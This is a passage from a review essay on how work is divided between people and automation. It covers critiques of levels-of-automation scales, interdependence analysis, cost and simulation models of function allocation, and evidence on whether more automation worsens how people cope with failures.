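| Monitoring and detection | An alarm system | Gathering information |
| Situation assessment | A program that helps to diagnose a fault | Analysing it |
| Response planning | A computerised procedure that recommends the next step | Choosing an action |
| Response implementation | Software that issues a series of control commands | Carrying it out |
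| Interface management | A screen that selects the right display by itself | None |

The last function is work that the computer system creates, such as finding the right page among many. The four-stage model has no separate stage for it, although it takes up attention that an operator could give to the plant.

O'Hara and colleagues also replaced the ten levels with five, adapted from a scale by Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA. The five are manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. A computerised procedure would normally run by consent, carrying out a set of steps and then stopping for the operator. The operator could switch it to shared operation to control each step. Under the guidance, people are generally in charge, but automation must start some actions that people cannot start reliably in time,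 such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

Most of the resulting guidelines deal with the interface rather than the choice of level. One is that displays should show both the automation and the equipment it controls. For example, if an automatic pump keeps refilling a leaking tank, the water level looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up. The operators then have to work out quickly whether the pump or the tank is at fault.

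O'Hara and colleagues found that much of the available research used students doing fairly simple tasks, and that studies often changed the level and function of automation together, so nobody could separate their effects. They concluded that designers still had no method for deciding which combinations of level, function and flexibility were appropriate.

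## 2002 to 2020: objections to allocating by levels, and the alternatives

Some researchers thought it was a mistake to look for the right level at all. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that no refinement of the Fitts list or its successors would help people and machines work together, because all such methods begin with the question of who does what.

### Whether a machine can simply take a person's place

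Dekker and Woods attacked substitution, the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. A designer who assumes this lists the tasks in a job, moves some to the computer, and expects the same work with less labour and fewer errors. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) explains that their title includes "abracadabra" because lists of levels give the impression that a designer can conjure up a working system by picking a line from a table.

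Suppose an air traffic controller finds conflicts by scanning the screen, and a designer gives that task to a computer. The rest of the controller's job changes too. While scanning, the controller also noticed that one pilot was slow to answer and that a storm was pushing traffic south, and this knowledge now has to come from somewhere else. The controller also has new work, such as deciding whether an alarm is real and remembering which aircraft the computer cannot detect. After a few months, the controller may look closely at the screen only when an alarm sounds, which the designer never intended. Dekker and Woods regard these changes in skills and routines as the real effects of automation, which a count of tasks on each side leaves out.

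Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had dealt with such changes by having designers check how each level they were considering would affect people. Dekker and Woods went further and wanted designers to stop asking what people should do and what machines should do, and to ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?"

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argued that designers should build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. For example, a conflict detector might mark the pairs of aircraft it is watching and let the controller dismiss a pair that is already turning apart.

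Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, agreed that such criticisms had merit but thought the proposed remedy could severely damage human factors as a discipline. Lintern argued that human factors is a field of analysis and design, and that its members cannot expect engineers to listen if they refuse to discuss which functions the machine will perform.

Lintern is right that someone still has to make the decision. The program that finds the two converging airliners will either send an instruction by itself or wait for the controller, and whoever writes it has to choose. A team that discusses only how the controller and the computer will work together still makes that choice, perhaps without noticing. But Dekker and Woods are right that the change can alter people's error rates, so any prediction based on the old rates, such as a simple comparison of person and machine, can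 be badly wrong. Their objection is much weaker against levels used as a description, since a table can correctly record who sends the instruction even if it leaves out what happens to the controller's habits.

A 2019 review by Roth and colleagues took a position between the two, keeping the question of who does what as one among several. According to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), the review concluded that allocation means exploring the trade-offs among several possible divisions of work. Those trade-offs include the quality of the jobs left to people and how people divide work among themselves.

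*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) extends the substitution argument to people who use AI to design user interfaces.

### Writing down who depends on whom

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues pointed out that a level of autonomy shows how much the machine does alone, but not what the person and the machine need from each other while they work. They proposed an alternative, coactive design, based on this interdependence. They also argued that the main approaches to cooperation between people and machines, including function allocation, supervisory control and adaptive automation, all rely on levels of autonomy to decide who gets which task. That claim is too broad, because Rouse's 1977 queueing model came before the ten-step scale and used the length of a queue instead.

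The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticized levels of autonomy in 2012, finding them attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning new systems. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, starts from the board's report. The myths it describes include the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension, that machines can simply substitute for people, and that full autonomy is always possible and desirable. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) reports that such beliefs are still common, even in workplaces known for advanced automation.

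Johnson and colleagues later developed their idea into a method called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks the job into tasks and lists the capacities that each task requires, such as a piece of knowledge or a skill. Each capacity gets a row in a table. The designer then names a possible performer and rates that performer with one of four colours:

- can do it all;
- can do it all, but not with complete reliability;
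- can contribute but needs help;
- cannot do it.

Another four colours show whether each of the other parties could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, must help for the work to succeed, or cannot help. The designer repeats this with a different performer. The designer then lists what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct for each arrangement to work.

For the two converging airliners, one capacity is judging whether the eastbound aircraft can safely descend to 23,000 feet. Suppose its pilot has just reported a storm by radio and a third aircraft is nearby at that height. The table below shows the row as a column.

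| Column in the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Computer as performer | Can do it all, but not with complete reliability, because it has no record of the pilot's radio report |
| Controller as supporter | Could make the judgement more reliable by entering the report |
| Controller as performer | Can do it all, but not with complete reliability, because a busy controller may overlook the third aircraft |
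| Computer as supporter | Could make the judgement more reliable by checking every aircraft near 23,000 feet |
| Observe | The controller must see which traffic and weather data the computer has used, and the computer must receive the pilot's report in a form it can process |
| Predict | The controller must know when the computer will send a descent, and the computer must have the controller's planned instructions |
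| Direct | The controller must be able to rule out 23,000 feet, and the computer must be able to bring the third aircraft to the controller's attention |

On the ten-step scale, a computer that recommends the descent and sends it after approval is at level 5. A controller working at level 5 could approve a bad descent because the screen does not show that the computer has no data about the storm. A programmer can see from the row what to build to prevent this: a place to enter weather reports, a list of the data behind each recommendation and a way to block a height. The analysis can also expose weak points, where the whole job depends on one party because only that party can supply some capacity and nobody can help.

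This is a much better description than a level number, but it takes longer to produce, and a whole sector might need hundreds of rows. The colours record the designer's opinion of each performer rather than a measured error rate, so the table does not predict how often the controller and the computer will miss the third aircraft. It also does not show which of the two possible performers to choose. The designer still names one in every row, which supports Lintern's view that designers cannot avoid deciding who does what.

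### What airlines and drilling engineers found

Some airlines once included levels of automation in their rules for pilots. A working group that reported to the FAA in 2013 found that several had defined the levels as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and on flights, a number of these airlines decided that the hierarchy did not exist. Jamieson and Skraaning quote the report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

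Airliner automation is hard to rank by level because pilots can select its features separately. The autopilot flies the aircraft, the flight director shows the pilot where to steer, the autothrottle controls the engines, and the flight management system handles the route. If each of the four could be on or off regardless of the others, there would be 16 combinations. Turning on one more feature adds automation, but it is not obvious whether an autopilot without an autothrottle is a higher level than an autothrottle without an autopilot. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

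Drilling engineers rejected levels at an earlier stage, while still designing their systems. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber. The society's technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing these ideas for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was attending, asked for confirmation, and Chapman replied that the concept was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

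The engineers' silence is weaker evidence than years of airline experience, because people may keep quiet for many reasons. Still, these engineers had spent several meetings on the scales and had good reason to want a tool that worked. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for their profession, includes a version of the ten levels, so the levels may be useful for introducing newcomers to the subject even if engineers cannot use them to decide what to build.

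The airlines object to the description, specifically to putting every design in a single order. Separate scales for the autopilot, the autothrottle and other systems would largely meet this objection, as would the four stages proposed in 2000. But Jamieson and Skraaning argue that as designers add scales to fit each system, they get closer to a separate theory for every situation and further from general predictions that would help with the next one.

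### Two axes instead of one

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that a single scale makes people think they must give up control to get more automation. Shneiderman replaces the scale with a chart that has automation on one axis and human control on the other. A digital camera is high on both, in Shneiderman's view, because it sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, while the photographer previews the picture, decides when to take it and can touch the screen to focus on something else.

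Pumps that let hospital patients give themselves pain medication show all four corners of the chart.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, the pump sets a suitable dose from sensor and patient data, and a hospital centre monitors many pumps |
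| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The pump sets the doses from sensor data and the time of day |

Shneiderman usually recommends the top right corner, where human control and automation are both high, but not for everything. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Too much automation can be dangerous. Boeing's engineers gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, and pilots were neither told about it in the manual nor trained to override it. Too much human control also lets people make deadly mistakes, so many jet aircraft have a lock that prevents pilots from reversing the engines' thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

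A high-control, high-automation design for the two airliners might let the controller drag the eastbound aircraft's planned path on the screen. The computer would colour every conflicting height red as the path moved, then write and send the instruction once the controller let go. The controller would decide what happens, with far less effort than under manual control.

The two-axis chart works because "control" can mean deciding the goal or deciding each step towards it. A photographer who leaves the exposure to the camera gives up a step but keeps control of the goal. The trade-off remains when the person and the machine control the same decision. If a patient squeezes the trigger again after three minutes, either the patient gets the dose or the lock prevents it, whatever the design. The second axis therefore corrects a fault in how people read the scale, but designers still have to make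 the choice that the scale describes.

Shneiderman also reads a goal of full automation into Sheridan and Verplank's list, which ranks options without recommending any of them. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the list more seriously than expected.

The proposal is weakest at predicting which designs will succeed. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, two designers could put the same system in different places on the chart, and nobody can test whether systems in the top right corner perform better. Cameras and lifts are good examples of successful design, but they don't show that the chart can predict success because Shneiderman chose them after they had succeeded.

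Shneiderman also rejects coactive design's view of the computer as a partner or teammate, preferring a tool that supports people. The distinction matters for responsibility, because a hospital cannot hold a pump accountable. However, the two approaches call for similar operator interfaces. Shneiderman's principles include a continuous display of what matters, feedback on every action, and actions that users can reverse. These largely meet the requirements for observing and directing in the interdependence table.

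Designers can combine the approaches. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on the four stages, Shneiderman's two axes and interdependence to analyse research done by people and AI agents together. It notes that labels such as "planner" and "critic" describe what an agent is expected to do but may not specify who has the right to decide.

### Holding back until the machine can do everything

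The alternatives described so far all let people and machines share a task. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, think sharing is usually the problem. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers should hold automation back and keep a person in active control until the automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then move to full automation in one step.

Their reasons begin with Bainbridge's points about leftover tasks and fading skills. They add that automation tends to help most when conditions are easy and least when people need help. Better technology can make this problem worse before improving it, because people come to depend on a system that almost never fails.

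Young and Stanton make an exception for tasks that need little conscious thought or a faster response than people can manage. Examples are traction control in cars and the computers that some fast jets cannot be flown without. These systems automate part of a larger job, but the driver or pilot was never consciously doing that part.

A strong argument against waiting is that imperfect automation could still save lives. Young and Stanton cite modelling by Kalra and Groves (2017) in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They answer that such figures may not account for the harm that automation does to human performance, and that engineers can get much of the benefit in another way. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, was developed partly because rear-end collisions made up over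 a quarter of all road collisions. The same sensors could instead warn drivers that they are too close or closing too fast. The driver would still be driving, so nobody would have to take over if the system failed. Young and Stanton also caution that drivers who can see better may take more risks.

Whether this answer succeeds depends on crash rates, which the principle does not include. Suppose that over some distance unaided drivers have 100 crashes and drivers with warnings have 85. If drivers who supervise partial automation have 70, following the principle leads to 15 more crashes over every such distance until full automation arrives. If supervising makes them so inattentive that they have 95, following it prevents 10. Young and Stanton have good reasons to fear that inattention will outweigh the benefits of partial automation, but they do not show that it usually does.

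Taken literally, perfect reliability is also an impossible standard, since no machine or person meets it. Shneiderman, by contrast, praises carmakers for moving step by step from anti-lock brakes and cruise control to lane keeping and automatic braking, because each step lets engineers learn from use. A company that skips the intermediate steps would have to learn from tests instead, or from running the automation in the background while a person drives.

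The principle is narrower than its name suggests, because it allows automatic warnings, which are a kind of partial automation at the stages of gathering and analysing information. Young and Stanton object to machines that choose and carry out some of a person's consciously controlled actions but still need the person as a backup. For the airliners, they would welcome the alerting design, probably dislike the proposing design because the computer does some of the deciding, and reject the controlling design unless it needed no controller. They count Kaber and Endsley among their supporters, although those two had hoped to find the best designs in the middle of the scale.

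Unlike the other objections, the cliff-edge principle gives designers a rule for choosing, which is to skip the intermediate levels. It still requires a scale, because designers must identify those levels before they can skip them. The principle rests on the prediction that intermediate levels generally do more harm than good, but it includes no way to tell when that prediction is false for a particular job.

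### The debate of 2018

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue in which specialists argued about whether to keep levels of automation. EE World lists some of the conceptual criticisms discussed in David Kaber's lead article: designers should not use some levels, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question. Kaber accepted that experiments had given inconsistent results, and that levels have little value for design if nobody can connect them to how people perform.

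Kaber proposed describing the levels in more detail. In the American standard for driving automation, for example, the car does most of the work at level 3. Kaber thought the driver should do more of the navigating, watching the road, monitoring the system, and stepping in at that level. Two engineers discussing a level 3 car might have quite different cars in mind, and a list of the driver's tasks would make the difference clear.

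Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detailed levels would improve predictions. They recalled Price's complaint that the necessary data on human performance did not exist, and finer levels require even more data. Five levels at each of four stages give 625 possible profiles, so testing 20 people on each would take 12,500 participants for a single job.

Researchers might not need to test every profile. If changing the level at one stage had the same effect whatever the levels at the others, they could predict all 625 results from 17 numbers, one for fully manual work and four for each stage. Whether Kaber's programme is practical therefore depends on how strongly the stages interact. Jamieson and Skraaning expect strong interactions in places such as nuclear plants, where they think the behaviour of the whole system cannot be deduced from its parts. The National Research Council's advice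 to have controllers speak or enter recommended instructions themselves relies on one such interaction.

Kaber also defended levels as handy, and as the best thing researchers could offer designers until they found a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative does not make a poor theory safe to use, and that holding on to it slows the search for a better one. Their reply is persuasive for safety-critical predictions, where false confidence can be worse than none, but less so for vocabulary, because engineers need terms to distinguish a computer that asks for approval before acting from one that does not.

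They also had questions from their own design work that levels did not help them answer. Should the operators of a highly automated nuclear plant deal with many separate automated agents, or with one that represents them all? Should one crew member communicate with it privately, or should the whole crew hear? But they did not want researchers to replace levels with another single idea, such as teamwork or trust, because that would just narrow the choices in a different way. John Lee, another contributor, similarly thought that looking at a system from several perspectives might be more effective than refining the question of who does what.

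Wickens defended the four-stage model as a source of testable predictions, mainly the lumberjack effect. This predicts only the direction of a change, not its size, but even that could help a designer decide whether a more automated system needs more training for failures. The defence depends on whether the effect holds for skilled people doing real work, which Jamieson and Skraaning dispute.

Sheridan, who co-authored both the ten-step scale and the four-stage model, was more doubtful than Wickens. Sheridan wrote that turning function allocation into a science for system design "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Sheridan could be right even if the lumberjack effect is real, because designers who agree on what will happen can still disagree about how much risk to accept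 in exchange for speed. Trial and error also costs much less in a simulation than in a working control centre.

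## 2013 to 2026: simulating and optimising allocations

Trial and error in a simulator still requires people, so some researchers have replaced them with software. They describe the work in detail, program a simulated operator to do part of it, and test many allocations by computer before anyone builds the system. Others write a formula that scores each allocation and search for the one with the best score.

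### A cockpit without a pilot

Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh, then at Georgia Tech, worked on a framework called Work Models that Compute. It breaks a job into small actions, each of which takes a certain time and reads or changes something in the surroundings, such as an aircraft's speed. The computer keeps a list of the actions in the order they are due. It carries out the first one, calculates when that action will be due again, and puts it back in the list.

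*Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) distinguishes taskwork, which the job itself requires, from teamwork, which the allocation creates. A pilot who controls the speed directly has one action to perform. If the autopilot controls the speed, the pilot must instead enter a target, which is teamwork. The modeller also records who is responsible for the result of each action. When the automation performs an action for which the pilot is still responsible, the model adds the monitoring this requires to the pilot's work.

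Eric Johnson gives the fullest account of the cockpit case in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, the final report on a NASA-funded project to which all three contributed. The team simulated a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles under four allocations. In all of them, the pilot extended the flaps and landing gear and ran the checklists.

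| Allocation | Pilot's other work | Automation's work |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Confirms instructions and monitors | Receives instructions from air traffic control by data link and manages the route and descent |
| Mostly automated | Receives instructions, enters them in the flight computer and monitors | Manages the route and descent |
| Mixed | Receives instructions, sets targets for height and speed, and monitors the route | Follows the route and flies to the pilot's targets |
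| Mostly manual | Receives instructions and sets targets for heading, height and speed | Flies to the pilot's targets |

The simulated scenarios included an ordinary descent, late permission to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. The team also varied how far ahead the pilot planned and how many actions the pilot could handle at once (3, 7 or 50). This gave 360 simulated flights, 90 for each allocation.

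| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight, with a limit of 50 at once | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions that belong entirely to one party, out of 21 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot is responsible for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times the automation interrupts a checklist or briefing, per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
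| Seconds spent over 400 feet from the planned path after a late descent | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

The pilot had the most to do under the mixed allocation, which combined setting targets with monitoring the route. Those 902 actions added up to about 40 minutes of work, although an ordinary run lasted only about 28 minutes. In the two most automated allocations, the pilot mainly monitored. Monitoring actions took longer on average, so the total time the pilot was occupied did not differ significantly between the highly automated and mostly manual allocations.

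The second row of the table shows coherence, or how neatly the work divides. A low score means the pilot's duties are scattered across the job, although the exact percentages depend on how the modeller groups the functions. The mostly manual allocation had the best score and no mismatch between who acted and who was responsible. But its pilot was interrupted about five times as often as in the more automated allocations, largely because the aircraft exceeded its planned speed more often, which set off an alert.

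The best allocation depended on the situation. When permission to descend came late, the pilots who set the vertical targets themselves broke fewer height restrictions. In the tailwind, the more automated allocations did better because the flight computer corrected the path continuously, while a simulated pilot might check it only once a minute.

None of the four allocations was best on every measure. In *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) recommend looking at all their measures together. These also include how predictable the pilot's work is and whether the pilot can adapt to circumstances. Pritchett and Feigh (2013) had already concluded that no design can maximise everything people want from automation.

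### How much the modellers put in

No real pilots took part in these flights, and some of the results follow from the team's assumptions. After a late descent, for example, the automated allocations did badly because the team assumed the pilot would not notice the flight computer's limit on the descent rate. When overloaded, the simulated pilots dropped monitoring first because the team had given it a low priority. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the simulation cannot confirm them.

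Johnson considers the measures validated because they detected problems that earlier researchers had described. This is weak support, since the team built the model with those problems in mind. The significance tests add little support because they compare conditions the team programmed, not a sample of pilots. The report itself recommends comparing the simulation with experiments on people. It adds that an entirely unexpected event is hard to simulate because somebody has to write the pilot's response in advance.

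The method is more convincing as a way to find consequences a designer might miss. Few people would guess from a list of duties that giving the computer the route but not the descent would create the most work. A team could run hundreds of simulated flights, pick the two or three most promising allocations, and test only those with pilots. Ijtsma, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstration of the "Work Models that Compute" Simulation Framework*, report that researchers had also used the framework for air traffic management and spacecraft operations, and had added robots that move around and break down.

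### Predicting the response to a failure

In the cockpit simulation, the automation sometimes reached its limits but never broke. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) describes three tools for predicting how well people respond when automation breaks. The "black swans" of the title are failures that nobody expects.

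All three tools include a model of where people look and what they notice. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the basic version:

attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is how far the eyes must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and value is the importance of the task the display serves. Reliable automation lowers expectancy, so the model predicts that people will look less often at the display that would reveal a failure.

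The Automation Design Advisor Tool applies this model to airliners' flight management systems. A designer enters a system's layout and behaviour, and the tool flags likely problems, such as a mode change shown only as a small code at the edge of the pilot's view. To validate the tool, five raters used it to assess three systems. A commercial system with known faults came last, a newer one came second, and one that human factors specialists had designed to fix such faults came first. The ranking matched experts' predictions, but it does not show that pilots make fewer mistakes with the systems the tool rates higher.

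The other two validations compared predictions with people's performance. In one, 36 trained participants moved a simulated space-station robot arm around obstacles under three conditions: by hand, with a line on the screen showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours and then completed six more trials, all without an automation fault. On the seventh, wrong coordinates led the path into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. People who had relied on more automation handled the failure worse. The model's predictions for the three conditions correlated at 0.97 with the results.

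The third tool, S-PRINT, predicts performance on long space missions. Participants operated the robot arm while supervising a system that controlled the cabin's atmosphere. A computer aid diagnosed faults in that system and recommended repairs, but one day it gave no advice. Across four conditions, with or without the aid's advice and with the arm at a higher or lower level of automation, predicted times correlated with measured times at 0.99 for detecting a fault and 0.88 for repairing it.

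These correlations are less impressive than they look because they involve so few points. With three pairs of random numbers, a correlation of 0.97 or more turns up about one time in thirteen. With four pairs, 0.88 or more turns up about one time in seventeen, although 0.99 would be rare. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the error. If a tool predicted that every repair would take twice as long as it did, the correlation would still be 1. The evidence is therefore stronger for using the tools to rank designs than for relying on their predicted times.

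The participants also worked in simulators, on tasks much like those the tools were built to represent. Jamieson and Skraaning complain of a discrepancy between models' predictions and what people observe in real life. None of these three validations could rule out such a discrepancy, because none compared the predictions with records from working cockpits or spacecraft.

### When a handover costs more than it saves

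In 2000, Parasuraman warned that making a model quantitative can make it less general. The cockpit model above, for example, would need a new list of actions, with new durations and priorities, before anyone could use it in a control room. Optimisation methods can apply to almost any job, but they need a cost for every part of it.

Suppose a job consists of tasks A, B and C, in that order, and each task is scored by the minutes, money or expected harm it involves. The scores are 4, 6 and 5 for a person and 3, 2 and 6 for a machine. Giving each task to whichever has the lower score assigns A and B to the machine and C to the person, for a total of 3 + 2 + 5 = 10.

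Suppose each handover between the person and the machine carries a penalty of 2 units, because whoever takes over has to find out what has happened so far. The table gives the result for all eight allocations.

| A | B | C | Cost of tasks | Handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | Machine | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Machine | Machine | Person | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Person | Machine | Machine | 12 | 1 | 14 |
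| Person | Machine | Person | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| Person | Person | Person | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Machine | Person | Person | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| Person | Person | Machine | 16 | 1 | 18 |
| Machine | Person | Machine | 15 | 2 | 19 |

The machine should now do everything, including task C, which the person does better. Giving C to the person saves 1 unit, but the handover adds 2. If better displays reduced that to less than 1 unit, splitting the job would be worthwhile again. Neither the Fitts list nor a separate expected-value comparison for each task would show this effect of handovers.

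Listing every allocation soon becomes impractical, since 20 tasks have more than a million. But a computer can work through the tasks in order and keep only the cheapest way of finishing each one with each performer:

1. Finishing A costs 4 with the person and 3 with the machine.
2. If the person does B, it is cheaper for the person to have done A as well (4 + 6 = 10) than to take over from the machine (3 + 2 + 6 = 11). If the machine does B, the cheapest total is 3 + 2 = 5.
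3. If the person does C, the cheapest total is 5 + 2 + 5 = 12. If the machine does C, it is 5 + 6 = 11.

For 20 tasks, this takes about 40 comparisons. The shortcut works because the cost of a task depends only on who does it and who did the previous task. This would not hold if the person tired, lost practice or had to monitor the machine throughout, as the simulated pilots did.

The method also assumes that tasks happen one at a time. *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a companion to the papers on modelling and measuring, describes a pilot who controls the aircraft's pitch while an autothrottle controls the engines. When the autothrottle changes the speed, the pitch changes too, and the pilot has to correct it. The pilot and the autothrottle interfere with each other continuously, so a designer would probably need a simulation to estimate the effect.

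### When one party should take the whole task

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, ask when an organisation that wants to minimise costs should give an employee's task to an AI system. They adjust the costs of the employee and the AI for risk, including unreliability, legal compliance and damage to reputation, and spread the cost of training the AI across the times the organisation deploys it. Suppose training costs 600,000 units, and each task then costs 40 with the AI or 100 with a person, including risk. The AI becomes cheaper once it does more than 10,000 tasks, even if its abilities never improve.

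Banerjee and Singh's central assumption is that the cost of an AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of a worker does with skill. Suppose a simple task costs 100 units with a person and 110 with an AI, and a difficult task costs 200 with a person and 150 with an AI. The person keeps only the simple task, which is why the model gives the surprising result that highly skilled workers can be more vulnerable than others. But if the AI's mistakes on the difficult task add an expected 80 units, its cost rises to 230 and the person keeps that task too.

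Banerjee and Singh present the assumption as a premise of their model and do not claim that it holds for all organisations. They also show that differences in risk between tasks can keep both people and AI employed, even without a rule requiring a minimum number of people. They derived these results mathematically and did not test them on real organisations.

### A formula for the cheapest level

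A designer who wants to share a task, instead of giving it all to one party, needs a different calculation. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, represent the level of automation as a number A from 0 to 1. The total cost of a decision is

cost of automation + cost of human oversight + chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm at level A × average severity of that harm.

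More automation reduces spending on oversight but lets more failures through. If the combined cost of oversight and failures is lowest at a level between no automation and full automation, a small increase from that level saves as much on oversight as it adds in expected harm.

For an invented example, leave out the direct cost of automation and suppose that oversight costs 20(1 − A)². One decision in a hundred fails, a failure causes harm with probability A², and the harm costs 1,000 units. The total is then

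20(1 − A)² + 10A².

This is 20 with no automation, 10 with full automation and about 6.7 at the minimum, where A is two-thirds. Doubling the severity of the harm lowers the best level to one-half. As with the ten-step scale, a middle level is best only if the curves bend.

Srivastava and Sah prove that their condition identifies the minimum if all the curves bend upwards, so that each further step in automation saves less or does more harm than the last. They also assume that the chance of failure does not depend on the level of automation, and that all harm begins with a system failure. Their model therefore leaves out harm from a person's own mistakes, which could make manual work look safer than it is.

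Measuring A is also difficult. Srivastava and Sah score a system on who decides, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect a failure, then take the highest of the three scores as A. A system in which a person must approve each decision scores 0.5 on who decides, but placing approval exactly halfway between deciding alone and having no say is arbitrary. Using 0.7 instead would not change which design is cheapest, but it could change whether the curves bend as the proof requires.

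They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 0.9 chance of causing harm, and infer that the release had a 98 per cent chance of failing. However, a single loss cannot show how likely it was. They also estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the loss by 83 per cent, but only by assuming that oversight would have lowered the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. The case does not test the formula, which remains a derivation.

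### Searching for a guarantee

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, look for a level of automation that can guarantee safety, regardless of its drawbacks. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as a car that shares control with its driver. Each level is a set of actions the automation may take. For example, one level might allow only an alert, while another might also allow braking.

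The driver in their study is a program built with ACT-R, a psychological model that imitates perception and decision-making in steps of a twentieth of a second. A learning algorithm presents this simulated driver with many sequences of events and builds a much simpler model of its responses. The algorithm corrects the simpler model whenever a test shows that it predicts a response wrongly.

A second program then treats driving as a game between the automation and the simplified driver. It searches for a strategy that avoids every unsafe state, whatever the driver does within the model. If an alert alone cannot guarantee this because the driver may ignore it, the designer can add braking and search again, or give the automation more information about the driver, such as where they are looking. Finally, the designer tests the strategy against the full ACT-R simulation.

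This avoids assigning a cost to a crash. However, searching for guaranteed safety may favour more automation than comparing costs would, because it gives a very rare driver response as much weight as a common one. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on a simplified driving scenario and had not yet used the step that feeds failed tests back into the driver model. No human drivers took part, and the guarantee does not cover anything a real driver might do that the learned model leaves out.

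## 2014 to 2026: whether more automation makes failures worse

Simulations and cost formulas depend on assumptions about how people cope when automation stops working. One possible assumption is the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine performance but makes people cope worse with failures. The experiments of the 1990s gave it mixed support, and most were too small to settle the question alone. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, and concluded that the effect is real. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, replied that nobody had shown it for skilled people doing complex work.

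### Eighteen experiments on one scale

The experiments measured success in different units, such as the seconds needed to find a fault or the share of correct decisions, so Onnasch and colleagues compared ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the conditions by their results on each measure, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

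Kendall's rank correlation (tau) compares the two rankings pair by pair. Suppose an experiment tests the alerting, proposing and controlling designs for the two converging airliners. Controllers are significantly faster with the controlling design than with either of the others, which do not differ significantly. Of the three pairs of designs, two fit the pattern "more automation, better performance", none contradicts it and one is a tie. The simplest version of tau is (2 − 0) ÷ 3, or 0.67. A version that allows for ties divides by √(3 × 2), which gives 0.82. This value appears several times in the published results.

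Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus, weighting every experiment equally, and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

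The routine benefit is well supported, as 12 of the 16 experiments found it and only one found the opposite. The evidence about failures is weaker. Five of nine experiments found that people performed worse after taking over from more automation. The tests were also one-tailed, so they checked for an effect only in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give p-values of about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the conventional limit of 0.05.

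Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no trend in four. One of the two in which it supposedly rose is the box experiment, even though Kaber and Endsley had said that automated selecting lowered workload.

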